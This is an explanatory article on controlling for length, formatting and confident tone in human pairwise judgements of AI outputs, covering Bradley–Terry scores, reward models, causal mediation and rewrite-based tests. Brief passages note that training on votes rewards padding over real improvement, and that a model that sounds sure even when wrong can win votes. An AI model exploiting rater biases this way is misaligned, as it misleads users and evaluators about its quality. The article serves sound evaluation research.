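# Holding length, formatting and tone fixed when people judge AI outputs

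## How raters judge AI outputs, and what a nuisance attribute is

People who build or study AI systems rely heavily on human judgements of what those systems write. They usually collect these judgements through pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called a rater, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use the picks to rank models and to train new ones. Besides the content of the responses, their length, layout and how confident they sound can affect which one a rater picks, so someone who wants to measure accuracy, for example, needs a way to hold those properties fixed.

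Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by some 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, who judged answers from 13 language models to clinical questions. Using a platform called MOOVE, the clinicians voted for the answer they preferred without knowing which model had written which answer. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with any negative score marking a clinically meaningful failure. Comparing each vote with the scores shows whether the clinician also thought the preferred answer was safer.

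Across the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the answer the clinician chose scored no higher than the other on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes, and no higher on accuracy in 39.0%. In 19.8%, it had no advantage on any safety criterion. The chosen answers were, however, systematically longer.

Most of those "no higher" cases are ties, which a five-point scale makes likely. Clinicians scored the winner strictly lower on harmlessness in only 4.0% of votes, and on accuracy in 2.1%, so they rarely chose an answer they considered more dangerous. But in close to half the votes, something other than harmlessness must have decided the outcome. Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the votes from one group of features at a time. Accuracy and harmlessness scores together gave a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit, where 0 means no better than guessing) of 0.551. A group of "surface" features did slightly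 better, at 0.588, but the label is misleading because the group combined length with the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, and completeness is part of a clinical answer's substance. The study is good evidence that clinicians often prefer answers they don't rate as safer, and that longer answers win more often, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between preference and safety is due to length.

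### From votes to scores

Public voting sites collect comparisons on a much larger scale. One is compar:IA, a French government service described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). A visitor types any prompt and gets two answers side by side, without the models' names. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the response they prefer. The site reveals which models wrote the responses only after the vote. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes.

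Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, works in much the same way. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* tells voters to "vote on which response you prefer" and gives no criterion. Voters are unpaid and may also declare a tie or reject both answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings. Anonymity stops a famous name from winning votes, but it doesn't remove the influence of length or formatting, which voters see before they start reading.

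The resulting data record which response won, but not why. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, remark that even the raters may not know why they preferred one response.

The simplest summary of such a record is a model's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Win rates depend on the opponents a model happened to meet, so both sites use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a score. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

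P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 75 comparisons out of 100. The odds are 3 to 1, and the fitted difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If B beats C in 60 out of 100, the difference is the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. A therefore leads C by about 1.50, and the model predicts that A would win 82% of comparisons with C, even if nobody has compared the two.

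Leading models score much closer together than that. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, the top two in Arena's overall ranking, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, had 1527 and 1520 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Arena's scale is like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 7-point lead means an expected win rate of 51%, so a presentation habit that changes one or two votes in a hundred could reverse the order.

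Developers also use the votes for training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that preference data serve as a stand-in because nobody can write down precisely what people want from an AI model's outputs. Developers use the recorded choices to train a reward model, which scores responses. They adjust it until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its scores for two responses, makes the rater's choice the likely winner. Then they tune the language model to write responses that score highly. The score is a single number that, according to RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reflects helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but also tone, format, length and taste. A bias toward long answers misleads people who read a ranking, and in a reward model it produces systems that write long answers.

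### Nuisance, noise and taste

A nuisance attribute is a property of a response that may influence a rater's judgement but is not what the evaluator wants to measure. Two other things can look like this influence in the data, and each needs a different remedy.

Some rating errors are random. A rater who misclicks or loses concentration is as likely to favour one side as the other. Such mistakes make all the models look closer together than they are, but more votes will reveal their true order. More votes do not help with a nuisance attribute, because it biases judgments in the same direction each time. Elhassan and colleagues say that more comparisons would make their own ranking more certain but would not make it a safety ranking.

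Not all inconsistency is random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These shifts would not have occurred if the annotators' errors had cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose sorting responses by type before aggregating them, to separate genuine preferences, which hold steady over time and across rewordings, from responses with no opinion behind them and responses produced by the measuring procedure.

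Genuine preferences also need to be kept separate from bias, since some people do want short or structured answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found such preferences in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses, with up to four models answering each prompt. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher out of 100. Length mattered less to participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments on other conversations, even when Chen and colleagues counted only comments from earlier conversations. The difference was modest, at 0.78 points per standard deviation of such requests, though the keyword rules used to find these requests caught only about a fifth of them. When these people reward a brief answer, their rating reflects what they want, and an adjustment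 that treated every effect of length as bias would remove that preference from the data.

A single vote for the longer answer doesn't show whether the rater wanted more detail, took length as a sign of effort, or hit the wrong button.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

Termignon and colleagues set out the biases they suspect in their own votes. Models whose answers are longer, more confident, more conversational or fuller of emojis may win over concise or cautious ones even where the information is about equally good. They add several influences that have little to do with style in the narrow sense:

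- the opening words of an answer may count for too much;
- voters may favour answers that agree with them;
- a fast model may seem more fluent or reliable than a slow one;
- some voters may not read both answers carefully before choosing.

They draw these suspicions largely from earlier research and do not test them on the compar:IA votes. They also concede that style bias is hard to separate from genuine preference.

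Length has the longest research record of the three main attributes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that annotators preferred longer responses up to the point where repetition became a problem. In PRISM, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature that Chen and colleagues measured, even though the responses had a median length of only 57 words. But Hou and colleagues found no significant effect of length in 12,249 comparisons by researchers of answers to scientific questions, and *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports a smaller length bias in experts than in other judges. Expertise doesn't fully explain the difference, since the MOOVE clinicians were also experts and the answers they preferred were still longer. Differences in analysis may explain part of it. Hou and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each answer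 and how much unique content it had, while the finding about the clinicians compares winners with losers without such adjustments. Thorough answers tend to be both better and longer, so thoroughness may be a confounder (a common cause of the length and the verdict), or length may be a mediator (a means by which thoroughness affects the verdict).

Formatting covers bold type, headers, bulleted lists and emojis. In PRISM, each additional standard deviation of lists and headings was associated with a score 1.93 points higher, about a third of the figure for length. Bold type seems to matter at compar:IA, where *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports 19.0% higher odds of winning for each additional standard deviation of bold type. Formatting is the easiest of the three to remove, since a program can delete the asterisks without changing the words, but a numbered procedure may lose some real value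 when it becomes a paragraph.

Confident tone is the hardest of these attributes to separate from content. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge opened around 1932" give the same date with different assurance. Chen and colleagues cite the Hosking study as finding that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. But a hedge also conveys information. If the system is often wrong about dates, the second sentence is more honest, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is responding to content.

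### Why raters lean on them

Checking an output takes longer than reading it. In the human study in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of 450-word stories on six dimensions, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. Reading both stories takes nearly four minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. These annotators had agreed to compare 60 pairs each. An unpaid visitor to a voting site has less reason to be patient, and verifying a factual claim means leaving the page. *Style Over Substance* reports that its crowd annotators did not check facts and its experts checked them imperfectly.

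In what psychologists call the lens model, a rater who can't check a quality such as accuracy directly estimates it from visible cues. Chen and colleagues' findings fit this account. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative (a standardised association of 0.09), but the density of numbers and names in the text, a crude proxy for factual detail, had almost no association with that perception (0.01). Both associations are small, and only the first is clearly different from zero.

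Relying on such a cue can be reasonable. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which uses legal tasks and outputs of known quality, the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of pairs. A rater who always picked the longer output would have beaten the human raters, who chose the better one 66.9% of the time. The shortcut fails when the cue no longer tracks quality, and training on votes encourages this because padding an answer is easier than improving it.

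Raters with time and a clear task can do better. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators of mathematical proofs sometimes unanimously reached verdicts opposite to those suggested by superficial statistics such as word count.

### The purpose decides

Whether an attribute is a nuisance depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If a hospital wants the model least likely to harm a patient, two equally safe answers should score the same even if one is 100 words and the other 300, so length is a nuisance attribute. The people judging mathematical proofs, by contrast, score conciseness as one of five dimensions of quality, so holding length fixed would remove part of what they set out to measure. Conciseness still differs from word count. Both annotators called one of two proofs more concise although the two were of comparable length, at 526 and 653 words.

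So evaluators have to decide whether a feature is a nuisance for each task, before they correct for it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, do this for 42 tasks that range from merging code to publishing jokes. They test whether each candidate feature reflects quality or is spurious, partly by checking whether it carries a signal from outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. As part of this test, a language model judges whether the feature has any value for the task. Two evaluators with different purposes could reasonably judge this differently.

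Once evaluators have named the nuisance attribute, they can act at four stages. They can change the responses, for instance by cutting both to the same length before raters see them. They can change the question, by asking which answer is more accurate instead of which is better, or by instructing and training the raters. They can adjust the collected votes statistically. Or they can correct the reward model that developers train on those votes. The first two stages belong to elicitation, meaning everything that produces the judgement, and they require new work from raters. The other two can start from existing votes, but they depend on the mix of long, short, good and bad answers those raters happened to see.

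## What it means, in causal terms, to hold an attribute fixed

An evaluator who controls for length wants to know how raters would have voted if two answers had been equally long. Nobody cast those votes, so this is a causal question about a change that did not happen. To answer it, the evaluator has to decide which answer to change, how long to make it, and what to add or cut.

### The graph behind a vote

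Statisticians draw such questions as a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt affects the content of each response, meaning the claims and explanations it includes and what it leaves out. The prompt also affects length directly, since people who ask for an essay get more words than people who ask for a date. Content affects length too, because a warning or a worked step adds words. Content and length both affect the rater's judgement, as do the rater's expertise, patience and taste, and that judgement determines the vote. On a public voting site the rater also writes the prompt, so another arrow runs from the rater to the prompt.

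Content affects a rater's vote in two ways. It does so directly when the rater values what the answer tells them, and indirectly when it makes the answer longer and the extra length looks like thoroughness. Length is therefore a mediator when an evaluator wants to know how much good content affects votes. If the evaluator wants to measure the effect of length instead, the causal graph is the same but content is a confounder, because it affects both length and the vote.

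Researchers have described length as both a confounder and a mediator. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which concerns reward models, drew it as a confounding factor that may share a cause with the features people care about. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) called it an undesirable mediator. The choice matters because the usual advice is to adjust for confounders, but to adjust for mediators only if you want to remove the part of the effect that passes through them.

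### Three reasons why longer answers win

Length is a mediator when a safety warning makes an answer longer and the rater takes the length as a sign of care. The warning then earns credit twice, once for its content and once for the length it adds. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes two tests that can separate these kinds of credit, with language models as the judges. In one test, the longer response contained only padding. In the other, the longer response was the complete answer and the shorter one was a truncated copy. Three of the judges favoured padding, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. The same three picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so a judge can apparently favour padding and still recognise missing content. A fourth judge slightly disliked padding (−0.12) and picked the complete answer 96% of the time.

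Length can also predict votes without influencing them. When a student asks how to solve an equation, showing the steps makes the answer easier to follow and also makes it longer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found an example, again with automated judges. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation of +0.60 to +0.74 for each of six judges. But writers whose answers ran to about 520 characters scored about the same on average as writers who used about 230 (0.875 and 0.868). Answers that covered more of the marking criteria were both longer and better, so treating the correlation as bias and subtracting it would have penalised the most complete answers. These judges worked from a rubric, which visitors to a voting site don't have, so human voters may still reward length for its own sake.

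Sometimes length is part of what the user wants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a simple model of this, in which the reward depends on how far a response's conciseness *z* lies from the best value for the task:

reward = β(task) × (z − γ(task))²

γ is the best level of conciseness and β is negative, so reward falls as a response moves away from γ in either direction. They expect γ to be higher for summaries than for creative writing. Setting every response to 300 words would suit some stories but be too long for most summaries. The evaluator often can't look up the right value, because many queries leave the expected length undefined, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out.

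A large set of votes will contain all three cases, often for the same prompt.

### Total and controlled effects

Potential outcomes give a precise way to describe votes that were never cast. V(y, y′) is the vote a rater would cast if shown responses y and y′, and it equals 1 if y wins. Each rater has a potential vote for every possible pair, but the evaluator learns only the vote for the pair the rater saw. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's setup, the prompt and the two responses are the treatment, like the drug in a clinical trial, and the vote is the outcome. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that y wins from the difference between R(y) and R(y′), the scores the rater would give the two responses.

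Now describe each response by its content *c*, with 1 for an answer that includes some important caveat and 0 for one that does not, and by its length *m*. Let M(c) be the length that a response with content *c* has when nobody interferes. Averaging over raters and prompts (the E below), two effects of the caveat are:

Total effect = E[R(1, M(1)) − R(0, M(0))]

Controlled direct effect at m = E[R(1, m) − R(0, m)]

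The total effect of content on people's judgments is measured with length free to change as content changes. The controlled direct effect is the effect of content when both responses are set to the same length *m*, and it is defined separately for each value of *m*.

Medical statisticians have another way of removing a mediator, which is to change the treatment but leave the mediator at the value it would have had without the change. This gives the natural direct effect, E[R(1, M(0)) − R(0, M(0))]. In *Mediation analysis*, Vansteelandt uses the example of a trial of microbicides against HIV, where the natural direct effect is the difference in HIV risk that researchers would see if condom use stayed as it was without the product. Subtracting the natural direct effect from the total effect leaves the indirect effect, which works through the mediator. Vansteelandt notes that no similar subtraction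 works for controlled direct effects.

Natural effects are more awkward to apply to texts than to drugs. Two people who receive the same microbicide may use condoms differently, but a 300-word answer has 300 words for every reader. Fong and Grimmer conclude in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that natural direct effects and similar mediation quantities are undefined for features of a text, because nobody can hold a text constant while adding or removing one of its features. They instead compare texts that have the feature with texts that lack it but match on other features. When the matched feature is length, this comparison has the same form as a controlled direct effect.

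### One caveat at two lengths

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache, and a good answer would warn people who take blood thinners. The scores here are invented. A short answer scores 0 without the warning and 0.3 with the warning crammed into half a sentence. A long answer scores 0.4 if it omits the warning and is padded with pleasantries, and 1.0 if it explains the warning properly. The Bradley–Terry formula turns differences between scores into win rates.

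| Comparison | Score difference | Win rate of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long with caveat against short without | 1.0 | 73% |
| Both long, with caveat against without | 0.6 | 65% |
| Both short, with caveat against without | 0.3 | 57% |
| Neither has the caveat, long against short | 0.4 | 60% |

The 73% is the total effect, assuming that answers with the caveat naturally come out long and answers without it short. An evaluator who "controls for length" could correctly report either 65%, with both answers long, or 57%, with both short, because the caveat helps more when there is room to explain it. Averaging over lengths gives other figures. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes a quantity of this kind, the average marginal component effect, in which the analyst chooses how much weight each combination of other features gets. The answer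 with the caveat wins 61% of the time with equal weight on long and short, and 63% with four-fifths of the weight on long.

The example also shows that subtracting a controlled effect from the total effect can mislead. Suppose the user asked for a full page, so both answers would have been long anyway. The total effect is then 0.6, and the controlled effect for short answers is 0.3. The caveat did not change the length, so the difference of 0.3 is not an effect that passed through length, though it could be mistaken for one.

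If one did attempt the natural split, the direct effect would be 0.3 and the indirect effect 0.7. Padding alone accounts for only 0.4 of the indirect effect. The other 0.3 comes from having room to state the warning clearly, which most evaluators would want to keep, so it would be misleading to attribute 70% of the caveat's advantage to length bias.

The evaluator therefore has to choose the length at which to compare the models. A company whose app shows answers in a small box needs the comparison at short lengths, while a service that writes full pages learns more from the comparison at long lengths. Someone who wants to know which model users will choose as the models stand should report the 73%, which includes any reward for padding. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses a baseline model's length, estimating how a model would do if its outputs were that long.

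### What votes can and cannot reveal

Recorded votes answer a causal question correctly only under certain assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three from the causal inference literature: consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and overlap (also called positivity). When all three hold, the average potential vote for a given prompt and pair of outputs equals the average recorded vote, and the evaluator can read correlations as effects. Each assumption is hard to satisfy with preference data.

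Consistency means that the recorded vote is the one the rater would cast for that prompt and those responses. This is nearly automatic when the responses are specified as exact texts, but the operators of compar:IA suspect that a fast model seems more fluent than a slow one. If so, the same words delivered at different speeds are different treatments. Consistency is harder to satisfy when the evaluator replaces texts with labels such as "long, no caveat", because many texts fit that label. If the long answer without the caveat had included a useful example instead of pleasantries, it might have scored 0.8, and the caveat would have won 55% of the long comparisons instead of 65%. Both figures describe the caveat's effect "at equal length".

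Unmeasured confounding arises when something the evaluator has not recorded affects both what a rater sees and how they vote. The most direct source is the rater who writes the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive complex, jargon-filled answers, and like such answers more than other people do. In an invented example, experts choose the detailed answer 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If experts cast 90% of the votes on pairs that include a detailed answer, the detailed answer wins 76% of recorded votes. If the evaluator showed the same pairs to a random sample of users, 10% of them experts, it would win 44%.

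Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the consequences on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged responses to one group of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another group for harmlessness. Another team had already added synthetic labels, so each pair of responses had a label for both aims. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. The share of comparisons in which the prompt type matched the rater's aim ranged from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. They then tested the resulting reward models on pairs where the two did not match, such as responses to a prompt from the harmlessness group judged for helpfulness.

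The simplest model got 60.0% of these mismatched pairs right after training on the 50% data and 54.9% after training on the 100% data. Guessing gets 50%, so the model lost about half of its accuracy above chance. A model designed to ignore the link between aim and prompt type did better through most of the range but also fell, from 63.7% to 53.5%. Meanwhile, the simplest model's accuracy on matched pairs rose from 60.9% to 64.1%, so a test set collected in the same way as the training data would have hidden the problem. Part of the final drop comes from missing overlap, because the 100% data has no mismatched examples to learn from. The task was also easier in one way than it would be in practice, because the researchers told every model the rater's aim, which a voting site usually doesn't know.

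Overlap requires every relevant combination of features to have some chance of appearing. To separate quality from length, we need enough pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. Strictly, the assumption applies to whole texts, but no dataset contains every text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume overlap in the underlying features, such as correctness and conciseness, and assume that those features capture everything that affects the reward. Their example of a rare combination is an answer that is both complete and succinct.

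Real data may not meet even this weaker condition. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) applies the condition to rankings, where estimating how length affects a model's win rate requires both long and short responses from that model. One model there wrote on average 1,883 characters more than the model it was trained from. The caveat itself may also be rare. Elhassan and colleagues found that cautious behaviour, such as escalating a case or declining to answer, was rare for both short and long clinical cases, so few votes show how much judges value caution at any length. Statistical adjustment still produces an estimate in such cases, by extrapolating from the pairs that exist. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made two qualities of answers correlate in training data, accuracy on answers where the two qualities diverged fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

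### Why one attribute of a text rarely changes alone

Making long and short versions of a text and assigning them to raters at random is not enough, although such an experiment is the obvious remedy. Political scientists found this with speeches and advertisements before anyone ran these experiments with chatbots.

Egami and colleagues begin with a codebook function, a rule that reduces a text to the attribute of interest. For a study of candidates' biographies, the rule might record whether a biography mentions military service. They assume that nothing the rule ignores distorts the comparison, and they call this assumption sufficiency. It fails easily when texts with the same code differ in other ways that matter. For example, two biographies may both report that the candidate served, while one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. The rule gives both the same code, but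 voters will react to them differently. Word count is also a codebook function, and it is a very coarse one.

Fong and Grimmer show that randomisation leaves this problem in place, because it makes the groups of readers similar but not the texts they read. In one of their invented examples, people receive campaign advertisements at random, and negative advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average. Discussing policy raises turnout, but only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss it, compared with two-thirds of the others. Comparing the two groups of readers therefore gives a drop of 10.7 points, which overstates the true effect by a third. The comparison recovers the true effect if the unmeasured features are independent of the measured one, or if they have no effect on the outcome.

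The problem is common in published work. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 that reported survey experiments, 66% might have confounded the feature of interest with another, and 97% used a single text for each condition. With a single text, even a manipulation that changes only the feature of interest shows its effect for that text alone. Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions, then measuring and adjusting for other features that differ between them. Unlike in most research, every possible confounder of this kind is in the text, where the analyst can find it.

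A language model asked to shorten an answer will drop words, and may also drop an example, a hedge or a caveat. If asked to lengthen it, the model may add facts. Generative models can easily produce many versions of a text, and Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use these models to make causal inference about texts more credible. The versions still need checking. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) includes a fluency scale that gives lower scores to altered texts that have become robotic, repetitive or off topic. A rater who rejects such a text may be reacting to those flaws rather than to the intended change.

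Adjusting for a text's observed length carries a different risk. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines a stage of training that changed how often a model's responses contained a disclosure and also made them about ten times shorter. When the researchers added length to their regression, the estimated effect of the training changed sign. They discarded this result because the training had changed the length. When a response from before such training is as long as one from after it, the first is unusually short for its kind and the second unusually long, and whatever made them so may also affect the outcome. The researchers instead assigned length targets and compared responses by target, regardless of the length the model produced. Assigned length reproduced most of the gap in disclosure rates. They concluded that length was enough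 to produce the gap, but that this did not prove the training had worked through length.

Egami and colleagues also warn that an analyst who searches a set of votes for nuisance attributes that predict winning, then estimates their effects from the same votes, can mistake chance patterns for bias. They recommend splitting the data at random, finding the attributes in one part, and estimating their effects in the other, which the analyst uses only once.

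### Does control throw away quality?

Many people's first reaction to length control is that it must remove quality, because long answers are often better. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) give the best empirical evidence for this worry in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, although their judge was GPT-4 rather than a person. They divide what a judge values into desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in a response. When they tripled a response's length by pasting it three times, which added no information, it won less than half its comparisons with the original. Detailed responses beat the originals, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects win rates mainly through information.

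That conclusion probably gives length too much credit. Triple repetition is a very crude form of padding, and three of the judges in *Judging the Judges* did favour padded answers. But the worry is sound. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) evaluated patient descriptions built around a structured account of how the patient thinks. The structure made the descriptions longer. On two rated qualities, Strategies and Appraisals, the structured descriptions kept more than 90% of their advantage after adjustment for length. On another, Threat, the advantage collapsed when the descriptions were equally long. The paper attributes this to mediation: the extra words were the content, so matching on length removed part of the structure's contribution.

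An evaluator can choose a comparison that keeps the quality. In the ibuprofen example, comparing two long answers preserves the 0.6 that a properly explained caveat adds to a long answer, and removes only the 0.4 that padding would have earned anyway. The comparison loses the quality if the evaluator fixes both answers at a length too short for the caveat, or subtracts the entire effect that passes through length. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, states a suitable aim, which is that length should make no difference to scores once correctness is fixed, so that a wordy wrong answer can't beat a concise right one. This doesn't require scores to ignore length everywhere. School maths problems suit this aim because the same correct answer can be a line or a page long.

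Other evidence also suggests that human judgements depend on more than length. In *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 3,400 replies from OpenAssistant, a collection that crowdworkers wrote and rated. They predicted each rating from word counts, character counts and the number of ratings, then tested whether replies with similar text had similar prediction errors. The errors were similar (p = 0.002), so the text carries information about the ratings that its length does not. Two rival tests on the same data missed the usual 5% threshold, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09. The result is also only an association, and their numerical summaries of the text can reflect tone as well as substance.

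The reply works best, though, where someone can check correctness or completeness without consulting the votes. For a request such as "tell me about Lisbon", no one can say how much of the detail is content and how much is padding. An evaluator could still report the natural win rate beside a controlled one and state the chosen length, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

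### Confidence

Tone is harder to hold fixed than length because well-placed confidence is part of a good answer. A system's knowledge affects whether its answer is right and, if the system reports its uncertainty honestly, how sure the answer sounds. Knowledge is thus a common cause of accuracy and tone, so a rater who can't check a date has some reason to trust the answer that sounds surer. This inference fails when a system's answers sound sure regardless of its knowledge.

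Suppose two models are right equally often, but model A sounds sure when it is right and hedges when it is wrong, while model B always sounds sure. When both are right, their answers look alike and the votes split evenly. When both are wrong, a rater who can't check the facts and gives an assured tone 0.4 extra points will choose B 60% of the time, so B wins overall because it sounds sure even when it is wrong. If the evaluator rewrites every answer in the same assured tone, the two models tie at 50%. This removes B's unfair lead, but it also removes A's only advantage, which was that it hedged when it was wrong.

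Whether that is the right result depends on what the evaluator is measuring. If it is factual accuracy, tone is a nuisance and equalising it makes sense. The evaluator must still choose a level, as with length, because two assured answers may produce a different verdict from two hedged ones. If the evaluator is measuring how far users can rely on what a system tells them, hedging is part of the system's performance. Fong and Grimmer reason similarly about negative advertisements. They regard an advertisement's tone as a consequence of its being negative, and so as part of the treatment and not a confounder to adjust away.

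A single adjustment for assertiveness isn't enough when its effect depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose well-informed raters add 0.4 points for assertiveness when an answer is right and subtract 0.4 when it is wrong. If half the answers are wrong, the average effect is zero, and an analyst might conclude that assertiveness didn't matter to these raters. The analyst has to estimate the effect separately for right and wrong answers.

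Rewriting an answer's tone can also change its claim. If a bridge opened in 1931, "The bridge opened around 1932" is true, but an editor who removes "around" to make the answer sound as confident as another makes it false. To learn how raters respond to confidence itself, an evaluator needs hedged answers that are right, confident answers that are wrong, and a way to tell which are right without relying on the raters.

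## Testing whether length, formatting or confident tone sways raters

The most direct way to test whether an attribute of an answer sways raters is to change only that attribute and see whether their votes change. The two versions of the answer form a counterfactual pair. Evidence from human raters is most plentiful for confident tone, less so for length and least for formatting.

### How to run the test

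A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose one attribute and write down what will count as changing it. "Longer" can mean more words for the same claims, or more claims, and those are different experiments.
2. Make two versions of each answer, for many different prompts.
3. Check that the attribute changed and that nothing else did.
4. Decide at random which raters see which version, and which answer they see first.
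5. Compare the votes.

Checking the edits takes the most work because software can count words, but a person still has to read both versions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed how confident an AI system's explanations sounded by swapping individual words, such as "might" or "possibly" for "definitely". They confirmed that the hedges and the confident words appeared where they should, and that the versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word). They had also planted errors in some of the explanations. Two annotators checked a sample of 120 and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%.

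Showing raters the two versions side by side is simple, but a rater who sees the same answer twice, once with "definitely" added, can guess what the researcher is testing. The researcher can instead have different raters compare each version with the same rival answer. If the long version beats the rival in 60% of votes and the short version beats it in 50%, the extra length added 10 percentage points to the win rate against that rival. A researcher needs about 400 independent votes on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference around the 50% mark, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600 votes on each version.

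The order in which raters see two answers affects their scores. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of answers from PRISM on a 100-point scale, one answer after the other. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher. If the long version always came second, a researcher would mistake this effect for a preference for longer answers. In the same study, a single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average of about nine raters reached 0.74, so one rater per pair is too few.

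### Rewriting, and the traces it leaves

Swapping words is enough to change hedges, but making an answer longer or simpler requires rewriting it. Language models do this cheaply. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice. They told it to change only one attribute, but it made other changes too, such as correcting nearly all typos whatever the instruction was.

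Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of the tidying. If a researcher shortens sloppy answers and raters prefer the short versions, they may just like the better spelling. Reber and colleagues propose rewriting the rewrite to put the attribute back, then comparing the two rewritten texts. Both have been through the language model, which removed the typos.

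Let *y* be an answer that has the attribute. Re(y, 0) is the version after a rewrite that removes the attribute, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is the version after a further rewrite that restores it. R is the score a judge gives. The attribute's estimated value for this answer is then:

With one rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

With RATE: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If an answer starts without the attribute, the language model adds it and then removes it. Averaging over all the answers gives the attribute's average effect. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for answers that started with the attribute and answers that started without it, because lengthening short answers may raise their scores more than shortening long ones lowers them.

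Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that should make no difference to the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When it was rewritten again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as more typos were added, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

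They ran a similar check on length, using a program that detects whether a review is positive, so its output should not depend on the review's length. As they made the long reviews in the data increasingly likely to be positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing "effect" of length. The estimate from a single rewrite drifted in the opposite direction, and RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

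Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The language model's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Typo correction doesn't bias the estimate, since GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions. Rewriting for length can. If the model drops a caveat when it shortens an answer, the caveat will probably still be missing when it lengthens the short version again, so the loss cancels out. But if it invents an example when lengthening, that example appears only in the long version, and RATE includes the example's value in the effect of length. Researchers therefore still need to read the pairs to catch such additions, even after rewriting twice.

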